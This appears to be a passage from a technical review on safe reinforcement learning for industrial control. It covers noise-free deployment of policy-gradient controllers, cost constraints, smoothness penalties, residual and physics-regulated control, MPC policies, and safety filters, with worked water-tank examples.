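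A sharp drop in the reward can cause a much larger shift. Suppose a policy holds the tank level at a target between −5 and +5, and the reward rises by 1 for each extra point of level but drops by 20 if the level exceeds +5. Without noise or disturbances, the best target is +5. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 on the level, the best target is 4.46, because a higher target would cross the limit too often. When the noise is turned off, the policy keeps this margin and needlessly gives up 0.54 points of reward.

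This loss nearly disappears if the plant has substantial disturbances of its own. If the level also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the best target is 2.96 without training noise and 2.93 with it. The disturbances already force the policy away from the edge, so the training noise barely changes the target. Many operators would also accept the margin left over from training because it errs toward safety.

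Montenegro and colleagues obtain their figure of 0.28 from a milder version of the same effect. Their reward rises to a peak with slope L and falls with slope L/2. Uniform noise averages the reward over a window, and the average is highest when the reward is equal at both ends. The centre of that window is σ/√3 from the peak on the shallower side, where the reward is Lσ/(2√3), or about 0.29 Lσ, below its maximum.

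### The price in training runs

Less noise reduces the loss at deployment but slows learning. In the GPOMDP example, reducing σ from 0.2 to 0.02 makes the scores ten times as large and the difference between the two levels a tenth as large, so the estimated slope is still 25.6. But the scores also multiply changes in reward unrelated to the draw, such as the effect of a disturbance. The errors they cause become ten times as large and their variance a hundred times as large, so the method needs many more runs to average them out.

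Let ε now stand for the acceptable shortfall in return. At a fixed noise level, both methods need on the order of ε⁻³ runs, and the deployed policy can still fall short by a further 3L√d σ. This is 1.2 in the example with L = 2, d = 4 and σ = 0.1. To keep this extra shortfall below ε, Montenegro and colleagues set σ = ε/(6L√d). In the same example, ε = 0.1 gives σ of about 0.004.

The number of runs then rises to the order of ε⁻⁷, or ε⁻⁵ if the plant, the reward and the policy are smooth. The extra powers come from a factor of σ⁻⁴ in the count at fixed noise, or σ⁻² with smoothness. Halving the acceptable shortfall takes 8 times as many runs at fixed noise. If the policy has to approach the deterministic optimum, it takes 128 times as many, or 32 times with smoothness. The paper presents these rates as proof that reaching the optimum is possible, not as a practical way to choose σ.

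The rates also help in choosing between the two methods. In the smooth case at fixed noise, the bound for PGPE grows with the number of parameters, while the bound for GPOMDP grows with the number of action dimensions times 1/(1 − γ). With one valve and γ = 0.99, that product is 100. Ignoring other constants, PGPE has the smaller bound for a PID rule with three gains (3 against 100), and GPOMDP has the smaller bound for a neural network with 5,000 parameters (100 against 5,000).

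### Conditions that plants break

The convergence results need more than a Lipschitz return. The table lists the main conditions with examples of what violates them.

| Condition | What it requires | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz reward | A small change in the command changes the reward only slightly | A fixed charge each time a pump starts |
| Lipschitz plant | A small change in the command changes the probabilities of the next state only slightly | On/off valves, valves that stick and then jump, a simulator with no random disturbances |
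| Smoothness | The rates of change also vary gradually | Actuator limits, policies with sharp corners |
| Weak gradient domination | Wherever the return is nearly flat, it is close to the best achievable | A reactor that can settle in a hot or a cold state, with a locally best policy for each |
| Well-behaved noise | Independent draws of a fixed size, with a smooth probability density | Truncated noise, noise that carries over between steps |

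Weak gradient domination is the hardest condition to check. It requires the shortfall from the best return to be at most α times the size of the return's gradient, plus a constant β. If β is zero, there are no bad local optima. Otherwise, training may stop up to β short of the best return. Linear plants with quadratic costs and linear policies have no bad local optima, but this is not guaranteed for a neural network controlling a nonlinear plant. Action noise can sometimes help, because the noisy return may satisfy the condition even if the noise-free return does not. According to the paper, no equivalent result is known for parameter noise.

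Only part of the theory applies when the noise is truncated to meet hard constraints, the remedy described earlier. Symmetric truncated noise is still bounded and has zero mean, so the limits on the loss at deployment hold, but the convergence results do not apply because the noise density drops abruptly to zero at the cut-off.

The theorems also do not cover methods that reward randomness, such as soft actor-critic. Montenegro and colleagues expect the objective of such methods to be even further from the best deterministic performance. Behrens and Ruder's swimming robot was still faster with mean actions, so deterministic deployment can work well where the theorems do not apply. Similarly, the tank's −h² reward violates the theorems' condition that rewards are bounded, but action noise does not change the tank's best gain.

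### Tests on simulated robots

Montenegro and colleagues tried both methods on the simulated robots Swimmer, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Each policy was linear in the state, and training took 2,000 iterations with batches of 100 runs. They tested noise variances of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and repeated each setting five times.

As the theorems predict, the gap between the noisy and noise-free returns widened as the noise grew, but the best deterministic policies came from intermediate noise. PGPE did best with a variance of 10 on Swimmer and 1 on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while GPOMDP did best with 1 on Swimmer and 10 on the other two. PGPE outperformed GPOMDP on Swimmer, which had the longest runs (200 steps against 100) and fewer parameters. GPOMDP did better on Hopper and HalfCheetah. These results match the trade-off in the bounds, although three robots are a small sample.

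This training uses too much noise and too much data for a real plant. The standard versions of these simulators limit motor commands to between −1 and +1. With a noise variance of 10, about three in four commands would hit a limit even if the policy's output were zero. Training on Swimmer used 200,000 runs, or 40 million steps. At one step a minute, collecting that many steps from the tank would take 76 years.

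### Noise that shrinks during training

A fixed noise level forces a compromise between learning quickly and deploying accurately, so developers usually change the noise as training proceeds. *Convergence Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods with Dynamic Stochasticity* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways of doing this.

The first, PES (phased exploration schedule), divides training into phases. Each phase runs GPOMDP or PGPE at a fixed noise level, starting from the parameters that the previous phase produced. In phase p, counting from zero, the noise is

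σ(p) = σ_max (p + 1)^(−y)

With σ_max = 1 and y = 1, the noise level σ is 1, then 0.5, then 0.33, and reaches 0.04 in the 25th phase. The proof relies on the return changing by at most L√d times the change in σ, so a policy that is nearly best at one noise level is a good starting point for the next. This requires the noise distribution to keep its shape as σ shrinks, as a Gaussian does.

PES reaches the best deterministic policy, up to the usual β, in on the order of ε⁻⁵ runs. The order is the same for small fixed noise, so the theory shows no gain in speed. The practical advantage of PES is that the learner does not have to start with tiny noise. Replacing the basic training method with one that also uses second derivatives lowers the order to ε⁻⁴.

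The alternative, SL-PG, learns the noise level along with the policy's other parameters, as is common in practice. It needs only on the order of ε⁻³ runs, but its guarantee covers the best noisy policy and does not bound how much noise remains at the end of training. If a lot remains, the policy may perform much worse once the noise is switched off.

The team compared the two on Swimmer over 5,000 iterations. One PES schedule had 25 phases of 200 iterations and ended at a noise level of 0.04. The other lowered the noise at every iteration and ended at 0.014. The table gives the average return with the noise off, with the standard deviation over five training runs, and how much switching the noise off changed the return.

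| Training | Return, parameter noise | Change | Return, action noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PES, 25 phases | 61.1 ± 1.1 | −0.12 | 28.9 ± 9.9 | +0.44 |
| PES, 5,000 phases | 60.4 ± 2.3 | −0.27 | 29.2 ± 8.7 | +0.33 |
| SL-PG (learned noise) | 61.4 ± 2.7 | −0.21 | 49.8 ± 13.4 | −1.19 |

Switching off the noise had little effect in all six cases, and the largest change was a loss of 1.19 from a return of about 51. The training method mattered much more. With action noise, both schedules got stuck in poor local optima and finished about 20 points behind SL-PG, which could adapt its noise to escape. A developer who uses a fixed schedule should therefore check that the noise has not shrunk too early, because a policy can lose little when the noise is switched off and still be poor.

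### Adding limits on expected cost

In a 2025 paper, Montenegro and colleagues extend these results from a single return to constrained problems, where a policy must also keep one or more expected costs within set limits. Their method, C-PG, has a version with action noise (C-PGAE) and one with parameter noise (C-PGPE).

C-PG puts a price λ on each cost. It minimises

J₀ + λ (J₁ − b) − (ω/2) λ²

where J₀ is the negative of the expected return, J₁ is the expected cost and b is its budget. With several costs, each has its own price. The method alternates between two updates. It first adjusts the policy to lower this sum at the current price. It then changes the price by a step size times (J₁ − b − ωλ), and never lets it fall below zero. Suppose the tank may spend 0.1 minutes a day outside its limits and currently spends 0.3. With a price of 2, ω = 0.01 and a step size of 5, the new price is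 2 + 5 × (0.3 − 0.1 − 0.02) = 2.9. The next policy update then gives more weight to staying inside the limits.

The term with ω damps the multiplier λ, which helps the method settle. The guarantee applies to the last policy that training produces, which matters because an operator deploys one policy. Many earlier guarantees covered only an average over training. The damping also causes a small overrun, because λ stops changing when J₁ exceeds the budget by ωλ, which is 0.029 minutes a day at λ = 2.9. The paper's remedy is to train with a slightly tighter budget.

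Switching off the noise can change each expected cost by up to L√d σ, just as it can change the return. For the weighted sum, the bound becomes

(1 + λ) L √d σ

With L = 2, d = 4, σ = 0.1 and λ = 3, this is 1.6, and the loss against the best deterministic solution is at most twice that. Removing the noise often reduces violations, but a policy that relied on randomness to stay within its budget, like the furnace with its coin toss, may then exceed it. A policy that only just meets its budget during training therefore needs another check without noise, or a margin of L√d σ if L is known.

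Finding the best deterministic policy within the budgets takes on the order of ε⁻⁸ runs, or ε⁻⁶ under a stronger form of gradient domination. If the noise can stay on during deployment, these fall to ε⁻⁶ and ε⁻⁴, respectively.

Montenegro and colleagues tested the switch by evaluating the policies C-PG produced during training both with their noise and with σ set to zero, comparing return and costs. They report that C-PG performs well against existing methods, particularly when the deterministic version is deployed. In a separate test of efficiency on a small grid world, C-PGAE trained a policy with 196 parameters using batches of 10 runs, while two competing methods needed more than 196 additional runs at every iteration. That policy chose randomly among discrete moves, so the result does not apply to deterministic deployment.

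All these guarantees concern expected costs, so none of them ensures that the tank stays below +5 at every moment, with or without noise.

### Learning without policy noise

Rozada and colleagues' method, D-PGPD, avoids the switch from a noisy policy to a deterministic one by training a deterministic policy from the start. It alternates between updating the policy and updating the weight on the safety constraint. With a known model of the plant, it takes on the order of ε⁻⁶ iterations to come within ε of the best solution. The same order holds when action values are approximated, provided the approximation error is at most on the order of ε⁴.

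Without a model, D-PGPD needs at most on the order of ε⁻¹⁸ simulated runs, where ε is the acceptable shortfall, according to Montenegro and colleagues. Halving ε multiplies this bound by 262,144, compared with 64 or 256 for C-PG. The bounds rest on different assumptions, so they do not predict how the methods would compare on a given plant. D-PGPD also handles only one constraint, while C-PG handles several.

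D-PGPD's other weakness is exploration. Deterministic policy gradient methods such as DDPG and TD3 can learn from data that a separate, noisy policy collects, which *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) describes as a way to explore more efficiently. D-PGPD depends on the plant's own randomness for exploration. In the tank, disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 would rarely move the level more than half a point from its set-point under the usual policy, so a run that started at the set-point would provide almost no data about the tank near its limits.

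## Building engineering knowledge into the controller

The training methods above treat the tank as a black box, although an engineer already knows that opening the inlet raises the level and that a proportional controller holds it fairly well. Engineers can use this knowledge to restrict the commands a policy may give, shape its reward, supply most of its action or fix the form of its rule. Some of these uses give a hard guarantee and others only make good behaviour more likely, but any of them can build a mistake into the controller.

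### Limits on the available actions

The strictest option is to leave a bad command out of the action space, the set of commands the policy can choose from. Suppose the policy sets the inlet valve directly. It needs a range of at least ±0.75 to match the tank policy at the limits, and if its output stuck at +0.75, the level would head for 15 points above the set-point. Now suppose it can only shift the set-point by an amount p(k) between −2 and +2, with the tank policy as the inner loop:

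u(k) = −0.15 (h(k) − p(k))

An output stuck at +2 then leaves the level only 1.5 points high. The tank stays within its limits under even the worst sequence of shifts if disturbances never exceed 0.7 points, because 0.8 × 5 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.7 = 5. But the policy can change the inner loop's command by at most 0.3 points a minute, so it can do little about a fast disturbance.

A rate limit caps how far a command may move in one step. With disturbances of at most 1 point, the tank policy never changes its command by more than 0.3 a minute, so a rate limit of 0.3 has no effect on it. A limit of 0.1 reduces valve wear but breaks the hard guarantee. If a steady disturbance of −1 has held the level at −5 and then switches to +1, the valve closes too slowly, so the level passes +5 seven minutes after the switch and peaks at almost 8. A policy with a rate limit also needs its last command as an input,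 because its next command depends on the last one as well as on the level.

Engineers can also rule out combinations of actions. If a vessel must never be heated and cooled at once, the policy can output a single number that opens the steam valve when positive and the cooling valve when negative, so that no output can open both. The risk is that an unusual situation may require a combination that the designer excluded.

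All these guarantees apply to commands. Bloor and colleagues list common limits in process plants, including limits on temperatures, product concentrations, emissions, inventories and valve ranges. Only valve ranges translate directly into an action space. The other limits depend on how the plant responds, so they need a model, like the 0.8 in the calculation above.

### Penalties for abrupt changes

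Learned policies can be jerky even on trivial problems. Mysore and colleagues built a one-dimensional task in which the ideal action equals the remaining distance to the target. The trained policies behaved almost like on/off switches and oscillated around the target.

The obvious way to reduce wear on actuators is to add a penalty to the reward. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to heating and ventilation, considers two such penalties for valves and dampers. The first is the total change in the commands, |a(k) − a(k−1)| summed over the actuators. The second replaces each change with log(1 + |a(k) − a(k−1)|), so that large random moves early in training do not dominate the reward. The first penalty is the same for one move of 1 as for ten moves of 0.1. The second is 0.69 for the single move and 0.95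 for the ten small ones, so it favours fewer, larger moves, which suits a valve that wears with every movement.

Mysore and colleagues put the penalty in the training objective instead, where it acts on the policy directly. Their method, CAPS, maximises

J − λ_T ‖π(s(k)) − π(s(k+1))‖ − λ_S ‖π(s) − π(s̄)‖

where J is the usual objective, π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and s̄ is a copy of s with a little random noise added. The temporal term, with weight λ_T, penalises different actions in successive states. The spatial term, with weight λ_S, penalises different actions in similar states, which makes the policy less sensitive to sensor noise. For the tank policy at a level of 4, the temporal difference is 0.12. For the oscillating policy u = −1.9 h, it is 14.8.

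The table gives fuller results from the drone flights described earlier. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten separately trained policies, and a higher fluctuation score means the motor commands changed more rapidly.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amperes) | Fluctuation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Earlier learned controller | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
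| Temporal term only | 7.82 ± 2.42 | 7.59 ± 2.24 | 1.10 ± 0.32 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 ± 6.85 | 4.59 ± 2.70 | 0.37 ± 0.22 |
| Both terms | 9.28 ± 2.31 | 4.86 ± 2.32 | 0.16 ± 0.02 |

With both terms, the current fell but the tracking error rose from 5.19 to 9.28 degrees per second. The penalty may not account for all of the reduction in current, because the team also replaced the earlier controller's elaborate reward with a simpler one. The last three rows are a fairer comparison, and they suggest that the spatial term causes most of the reduction in current and most of the increase in tracking error.

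Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the temporal term is enough. If two states can lead to the same next state, the term pulls both actions towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other. They prove that the average squared difference between two such actions is at most twice the temporal penalty, which is also squared in their version. They also raise the penalty's weight steadily from zero during training, so that the policy learns the task before it learns to be smooth. On five simulated tasks with two training methods, this reduced the fluctuation score by 63.2% on average. The gradual increase mattered most on a four-legged robot trained with soft actor-critic, where the return was 3,656 without a penalty, 2,572 with the full penalty from the start and 4,251 with the gradual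 increase.

The drone results suggest otherwise, since the temporal term alone left almost seven times as much fluctuation as both terms together. Ahn and colleagues' policies did stay smoother than unpenalised ones when tested with added sensor noise. But the proof only helps where neighbouring states often lead to the same next state, and a plant with few disturbances may have little of that overlap. An engineer would do well to try both versions on the hardware.

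Another variant penalises changes in the rate of change. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) includes such a term. It does not penalise a valve that closes by 0.2 every minute, but heavily penalises one that alternates between changes of +0.2 and −0.2.

Smoothness penalties do not guarantee anything about any single command. If the penalty weight is too high, the policy responds sluggishly when it should act fast. Ahn and colleagues also cite earlier findings that penalties in the reward can increase oscillation when the task itself gives rewards only rarely.

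Mysore and colleagues found that filtering a policy's output after training was unreliable. On their one-dimensional task, two common filters caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third made the policy lose control completely. The network had learned to control a plant that responded at once, and filtering added a delay. A rate limit added after training could cause the same problem, so it is safer to train the policy with the limit in place.

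### A learned correction to a conventional controller

In residual control, a conventional controller computes a command and the learned policy adds a correction. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) introduced the method for assembly tasks in which conventional control handles free movement well but contact between parts badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks* (2019) uses a particularly simple version, in which a proportional controller moves the gripper from 5 cm above the goal to the goal in about ten steps. The policy learns only the correction, so exploration starts from sensible behaviour.

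For the tank, with a correction w(k) that can never exceed b in either direction,

u(k) = −0.15 h(k) + w(k), |w(k)| ≤ b

Designers can enforce the bound by passing the network's output through a function that levels off at ±b. Whatever the network has learned, the total command stays within b of the conventional one. Inside the tank's limits it therefore never exceeds 0.75 + b. The level follows

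h(k+1) = 0.8 h(k) + w(k) + d(k)

and a tank that starts within its limits stays there if b + D ≤ 1, where D is the largest disturbance. This is the same condition as for truncated noise, because the calculation assumes that the correction always pushes the wrong way. A good correction does the opposite. With b = 0.4 and a steady extra feed of 0.5, a correction of −0.4 brings the level from 2.5 points high down to 0.5.

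Some designs restrict when the correction acts as well as how large it is. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) starts the correction at zero, so that the first policy is exactly the certified controller, and turns it off near the target. Each training update goes through a projection meant to keep the combined controller safe. In *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023) activate the learned part only when a statistical model detects abnormal operation, so operators would keep the controller they know during normal operation. They tested this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant.

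The policy and the conventional controller can also work against each other. If the controller has an integral part, it gradually cancels a lasting correction from the policy as it would any other disturbance, so the designer has to let the policy move the set-point instead. The policy can conflict with a safety component too. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) reports that in an earlier design, which added learned torques to a robot arm's controller, the protective shield was active up to about 70% of the time on arms with many joints. When a shield overrides a policy that often, the policy contributes little. In the 2026 design, the policy adjusts the controller's parameters instead, so it has fewer numbers to choose and the set of permissible choices is simpler to describe.

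### Physics-regulated reinforcement learning

A bound on the correction doesn't tell the policy which corrections are useful. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Safety Guarantee*, derive both the conventional controller and the reward from the same linear model of the plant. Their method, Phy-DRL, assumes

s(k+1) = A s(k) + B a(k) + f(s(k), a(k))

where the engineer knows A and B, and f is everything the model leaves out. The action is F s(k) plus a learned part. A standard numerical solver finds F together with a matrix P that defines a measure of distance from the target, V(s) = sᵀPs. The states with V ≤ 1 form a safety envelope inside the plant's limits.

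The main part of the reward is the value of V that the model predicts for the next step without any correction, minus the value that actually occurs. For the tank, V = h²/25 and the reward is

[0.64 h(k)² − h(k+1)²] / 25

From a level of 4, the model predicts a level of 3.2. If an extra feed of 0.5 arrives and the policy makes no correction, the level is 3.7 and the reward is −0.138. With a correction of −0.4, the level is 3.3 and the reward is −0.026. The reward is therefore higher when the policy corrects for what the model did not predict.

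Cao and colleagues prove that the state never leaves the envelope if V never exceeds the model's prediction by 1 − α or more. The model-based controller alone would multiply V by at most α at each step, so a state with V ≤ 1 would lead to another with V below 1. In their example α is 0.8, so the excess must stay below 0.2. The proof assumes that the trained policy meets this condition on the real plant. The reward encourages the policy to meet it, but training doesn't ensure that it will. The paper suggests checking the condition by estimating f from recorded data.

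The successor papers keep the two-part action and add to it. *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) edits the neural networks so that they strictly conform to what the engineer knows about the form of the policy and the value function. *Physics-model-guided Worst-case Sampling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concentrates training on the most dangerous states, which ordinary sampling may rarely produce. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) makes the Phy-DRL policy one part of a larger system that has to keep the real plant inside the envelope even when the simulator was wrong. The larger system is in effect a safeguard in case the theorem's condition fails after deployment.

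### MPC as the policy

An MPC controller already contains a model, a cost and explicit limits, and learning can adjust all three. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*, a pair of papers by Gros and Zanon (2019), the policy finds the plan that minimises a cost Φ(x, u, θ), subject to a model of the plant and to the limits, and applies the plan's first action. The variables x and u are the planned states and actions, and θ contains the parameters that training may change. The policy has no neural network, and every action it produces satisfies the limits according to the model.

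Limits on the controller's commands must allow for errors in the model. Suppose the model predicts the tank's next level as 0.95h + u, where h is the current level and u is the command, with an error of at most 1 in either direction. The next level is certain to stay within ±5 only if the command lies between −4 − 0.95h and 4 − 0.95h. At a level of 4, the command can be at most 0.2.

Training could weaken this protection by changing the model. If the reward favours a high level, it pays to assume that errors never exceed 0.5, because the policy can then run closer to the limit. Gros and Zanon prevent this by restricting each update. An ordinary gradient step minimises

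½ ‖θ − θ_old‖² + α gᵀ(θ − θ_old)

where g is the estimated gradient of the cost and α is now the step size. They solve the same problem with an added condition, that every recorded transition must lie within the errors the new model allows. Suppose the log contains a level of 2 and a command of −0.3, followed by a level of 2.4. The model predicted 1.6, so the error was 0.8, and training can't reduce the assumed range below 0.8 unless it also changes the model to fit the data better. A finite log may not contain the largest error, however, so Gros and Zanon note that safety then holds with a probability below 1. The calculation also grows with the amount of data.

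Exploration inside the limits is harder than it sounds. Suppose the tank's level is 4, the policy's command is 0.1, and the exploration noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. About 31% of draws would exceed the safe maximum of 0.2. The paper on stochastic policies considers three ways to deal with them:

- **Draw again until the command is safe.** Each check requires solving an optimisation problem. The training method also needs to know how the probability of a safe draw changes with θ, which is expensive to estimate.
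- **Make commands with a low MPC cost more likely.** Drawing a single command from such a distribution can require solving the MPC problem many times.
- **Add a random term to the MPC cost and solve once.** The result is always safe, but many different draws give a command exactly on the limit. The distribution then has a spike there, and the score that policy gradient methods use is not defined.

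Gros and Zanon choose the random cost and smooth the limits slightly, so that commands crowd near the boundary without landing on it.

Gros and Zanon show that the deterministic version has a related problem because safe exploration near a limit is off-centre. In the tank example, redrawing unsafe commands would give an average of about 0 instead of 0.1. The shifted average and reduced spread bias the estimated gradient unless the method corrects for them. Gros and Zanon provide both corrections, but they had not yet studied how much harm leaving them out does.

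Both versions were tested on a simulated plant with two state variables that had to stay inside a circle. The initial model had the wrong dynamics and the wrong strength for both actuators. Over repeated updates, the cost fell and the trajectories stayed within the limit, both for a stable plant and for one that was unstable without control. The unstable plant needed smaller updates, and the stochastic version seemed to need more computation. The learned model did not move towards the real plant, because training changed it in whatever way reduced the cost. An engineer who opens the controller later therefore can't read its model as a description of the plant.

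More recent work combines MPC and learning in other ways. In their 2026 overview, Schoellig and colleagues describe tuning an MPC or PID controller with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model of how performance depends on the controller's settings and uses it to choose which settings to try next. This takes only a few trials, often directly on the hardware, and the tuned controller keeps the properties of its structure. Another approach trains a fast neural network to imitate an MPC controller. Because the network makes errors, it can violate limits that the MPC controller would have satisfied, so the designer has to add a safety margin or project the network's commands into the permitted set.

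### Structure inside the rule

Engineers can build knowledge of a plant into the structure of a neural network, for example by making the network monotone, so that its output can only fall, or only rise, as a given input rises. One way to do this is to keep the relevant weights positive and use activation functions that never decrease, then reverse the sign of the output if necessary. A monotone tank policy never opens the inlet further because the level has risen. The policy is also easy to check over a range of levels. If it commands −0.45 at a level of 3 and −0.75 at 5, its commands at all levels between 3 and 5 lie between those two values.

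Monotonicity doesn't make a policy stable, since u = −1.9 h is monotone but makes the level oscillate for most of an hour. If the command is zero at the set-point and its slope is limited so that it falls by between 0.15 and 1.75 for each extra point of level, the deviation shrinks to at most 0.8 of its size each minute, before disturbances. The tank then keeps its original guarantee for disturbances of up to 1 point, whatever the exact shape of the policy.

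Another option is to build symmetry into the policy. For any network g, the policy [g(h) − g(−h)]/2 responds equally strongly to a high and a low level. It always gives zero at the set-point, and training above the set-point also trains its response below. The quadrotor work on equivariant learning mentioned earlier uses the same idea. But a real tank may not be symmetric. It may fill quickly through a pump and drain slowly by gravity, and an overflow may be far more serious than a low level.

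A PID-shaped policy has even less freedom, with only three gains to learn. For the tank, with an integral part that acts on the sum of all earlier deviations,

u(k) = −0.15 h(k) − K_I [h(0) + … + h(k−1)]

the loop is stable if K_I lies between 0 and 0.2. Any fixed value in that range removes the 2.5-point offset from a steady disturbance. An engineer can therefore give training this range and check the result by hand. If the policy changes its gains while running, stability at each fixed setting is no longer enough, because switching between individually stable settings can destabilise a loop. Three gains also can't represent every good policy, especially for a plant that behaves differently at high and low load.

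### When the knowledge is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that wrong knowledge locks in wrong behaviour. Existing tests under model error are somewhat reassuring. Cao and colleagues derived their model of a pendulum on a cart without friction, then simulated it with friction. In the trajectory they show, the system left its safety bounds under the model-based controller alone, while the combined controller kept the pendulum upright. In the 2018 robot assembly task, the hand-designed controller failed when the blocks started at uncertain angles, but the version with a learned correction succeeded after less than three hours of training. Gros and Zanon's policy also improved despite its wrong initial model.

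However, in these tests the engineers' knowledge was incomplete or somewhat inaccurate, and it still pointed in roughly the right direction. Suppose the tank's valve passes only half the expected flow. The conventional controller then tolerates disturbances of 0.625 instead of 1, and a correction of up to 0.4 can raise this to 0.825. Now suppose someone has wired the valve backwards. The level follows

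h(k+1) = 1.10 h(k) − w(k) + d(k)

and once it is more than 4 points from the set-point, no correction of up to 0.4 can bring it back, even without disturbances. An unrestricted policy could learn to reverse its commands. The bound that protects the plant from a bad policy also protects a bad conventional controller from correction.

A policy can have the wrong sign even without a wiring mistake, because the effect of an action can reverse as conditions in the plant change. In a furnace that is short of air, opening the air damper raises the temperature. Once there is enough air to burn all the fuel, opening it further cools the furnace. A monotone policy that opens the damper whenever the furnace is too cold will then make it colder and respond by opening the damper more. Training can't fix this, because the network can't represent the right response.

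A controller with an explicit error range can reveal some of these mistakes. In Gros and Zanon's method, a transition outside the assumed range is direct evidence that the model is wrong. A monotone network has no such check, so engineers have to test the assumed direction of response on the plant itself, for example by moving the damper in small steps at low, normal and high load.

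## Safety filters that correct an action before it is carried out

A fixed bound on a policy's output is the same in every state, so it has to be tight enough for the worst one. A safety filter instead checks each command against the plant's current state, just before the command reaches the valve. One control step runs as follows:

1. The policy reads the state and proposes a command.
2. The filter uses a model of the plant to test whether the plant can stay within its limits if the command goes ahead.
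3. If it can, the command passes unchanged. If not, the filter changes the command as little as possible or replaces it with one from a backup controller.
4. The actuator carries out the result.

The filter's test does not depend on how the policy computed the proposed action, so the same filter can check actions from a neural network or a PID loop. The filter does not replace the plant's interlocks.

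### Barrier functions

A barrier function b measures the distance to a limit. It is positive inside the limit, zero on it and negative beyond it. For the tank's upper limit, b = 5 − h. A control barrier function filter restricts how fast this distance may shrink:

b(k+1) ≥ (1 − α) b(k)

where α lies between 0 and 1. If b starts at zero or above and the condition holds at every step, b can never become negative. This is the forward invariance described earlier.

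Take α = 0.5, so that the distance may shrink by at most half in a minute, and a level of 4. The distance is 1 now and must be at least 0.5 a minute later, so the next level can be at most 4.5. Without disturbances,

0.95 × 4 + u ≤ 4.5, so u ≤ 0.7

If the policy proposes 1.2, which would take the level exactly to 5, the filter sends 0.7 to the valve. If disturbances can add up to 0.5, the condition becomes 3.8 + u + 0.5 ≤ 4.5, and the largest permitted command falls to 0.2. For any level h and largest disturbance D, the cap is

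u ≤ 2.5 − 0.45 h − D

and the lower limit gives a similar floor.

The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. At a level of 4 without disturbances, the cap is 0.3 for α = 0.1 and 1.2 for α = 1. Setting α = 1 only requires the next level to stay within the limit. The allowance for disturbances matters more. If an engineer leaves it out, a policy that always commands the maximum can drive the level up to 6 under a steady disturbance of 0.5, because 2.5 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 = 6. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) analyses this kind of mismatch between model and plant.

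With several commands, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖a − a_proposed‖² subject to the barrier conditions

Finding the smallest correction is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the approach for cruise control and lane keeping. Suppose the tank had two inlet valves, one with half the effect of the other, and the policy proposed 1.0 for the strong valve and 0.4 for the weak one. The combined effect would be 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2, which exceeds the cap of 0.7. The smallest correction subtracts 0.4 from the strong valve and 0.2 from the weak one, which reduces the combined effect to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7.

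Machines with momentum need a condition that starts braking early. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, use the following rule for a robot joint at position q with speed v and upper limit q_max:

acceleration ≤ −λ v + (λ²/4ζ²) (q_max − q)

The settings λ and ζ determine how sharply the joint brakes. With λ = 10 and ζ = 1, a joint 0.1 radians from its limit and approaching it at 1 radian per second must decelerate at 7.5 radians per second squared or more.

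### Predictive filters

A test that covers only the next step can approve a command that makes a later safety violation unavoidable. Suppose the tank's valve can change by at most 0.1 per minute, its last command was 0.6 and there are no disturbances. At a level of 4, the policy proposes 0.7, which the barrier condition allows. Even if the valve then closes as fast as it can, the next three levels are 4.5, 4.88 and 5.13.

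A predictive filter searches for a complete plan instead. The plan's first command must be as close as possible to the proposed one, every predicted state must stay within the limits, and the plan must end in a terminal region where a known controller can hold the plant indefinitely. As in MPC, the filter carries out only the first command and then plans again, but it uses the planning to correct another policy's commands. In the example, the filter lowers the proposed command from 0.7 to about 0.626, and the planned levels peak almost exactly at 5.

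In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), a filter that finds no new plan falls back on the previous one, which still leads to the terminal region. If the model is uncertain, the planned states must keep a distance from the limits that grows along the plan, and the guarantee holds with a chosen probability. Schoellig and colleagues explain that the terminal region can be small because planning extends the range of states from which the filter can certify safety.

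This range requires more computation. A linear plant with linear limits still gives a quadratic program, but a nonlinear plant gives a much harder problem that may have several local solutions. Model predictive shielding, a variant that needs less computation, simulates a fixed backup policy from the next state and checks that the plant stays within the limits.

Even small model errors can put the plant in a state from which no plan meets the limits. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) addresses this with a second planning problem that penalises violations instead of forbidding them. This problem always has a solution, and the solution steers the plant back to states where the original filter works.

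### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, replaces a rejected command outright. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that needs no guarantees, a backup controller that keeps the plant safe, and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the architecture to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

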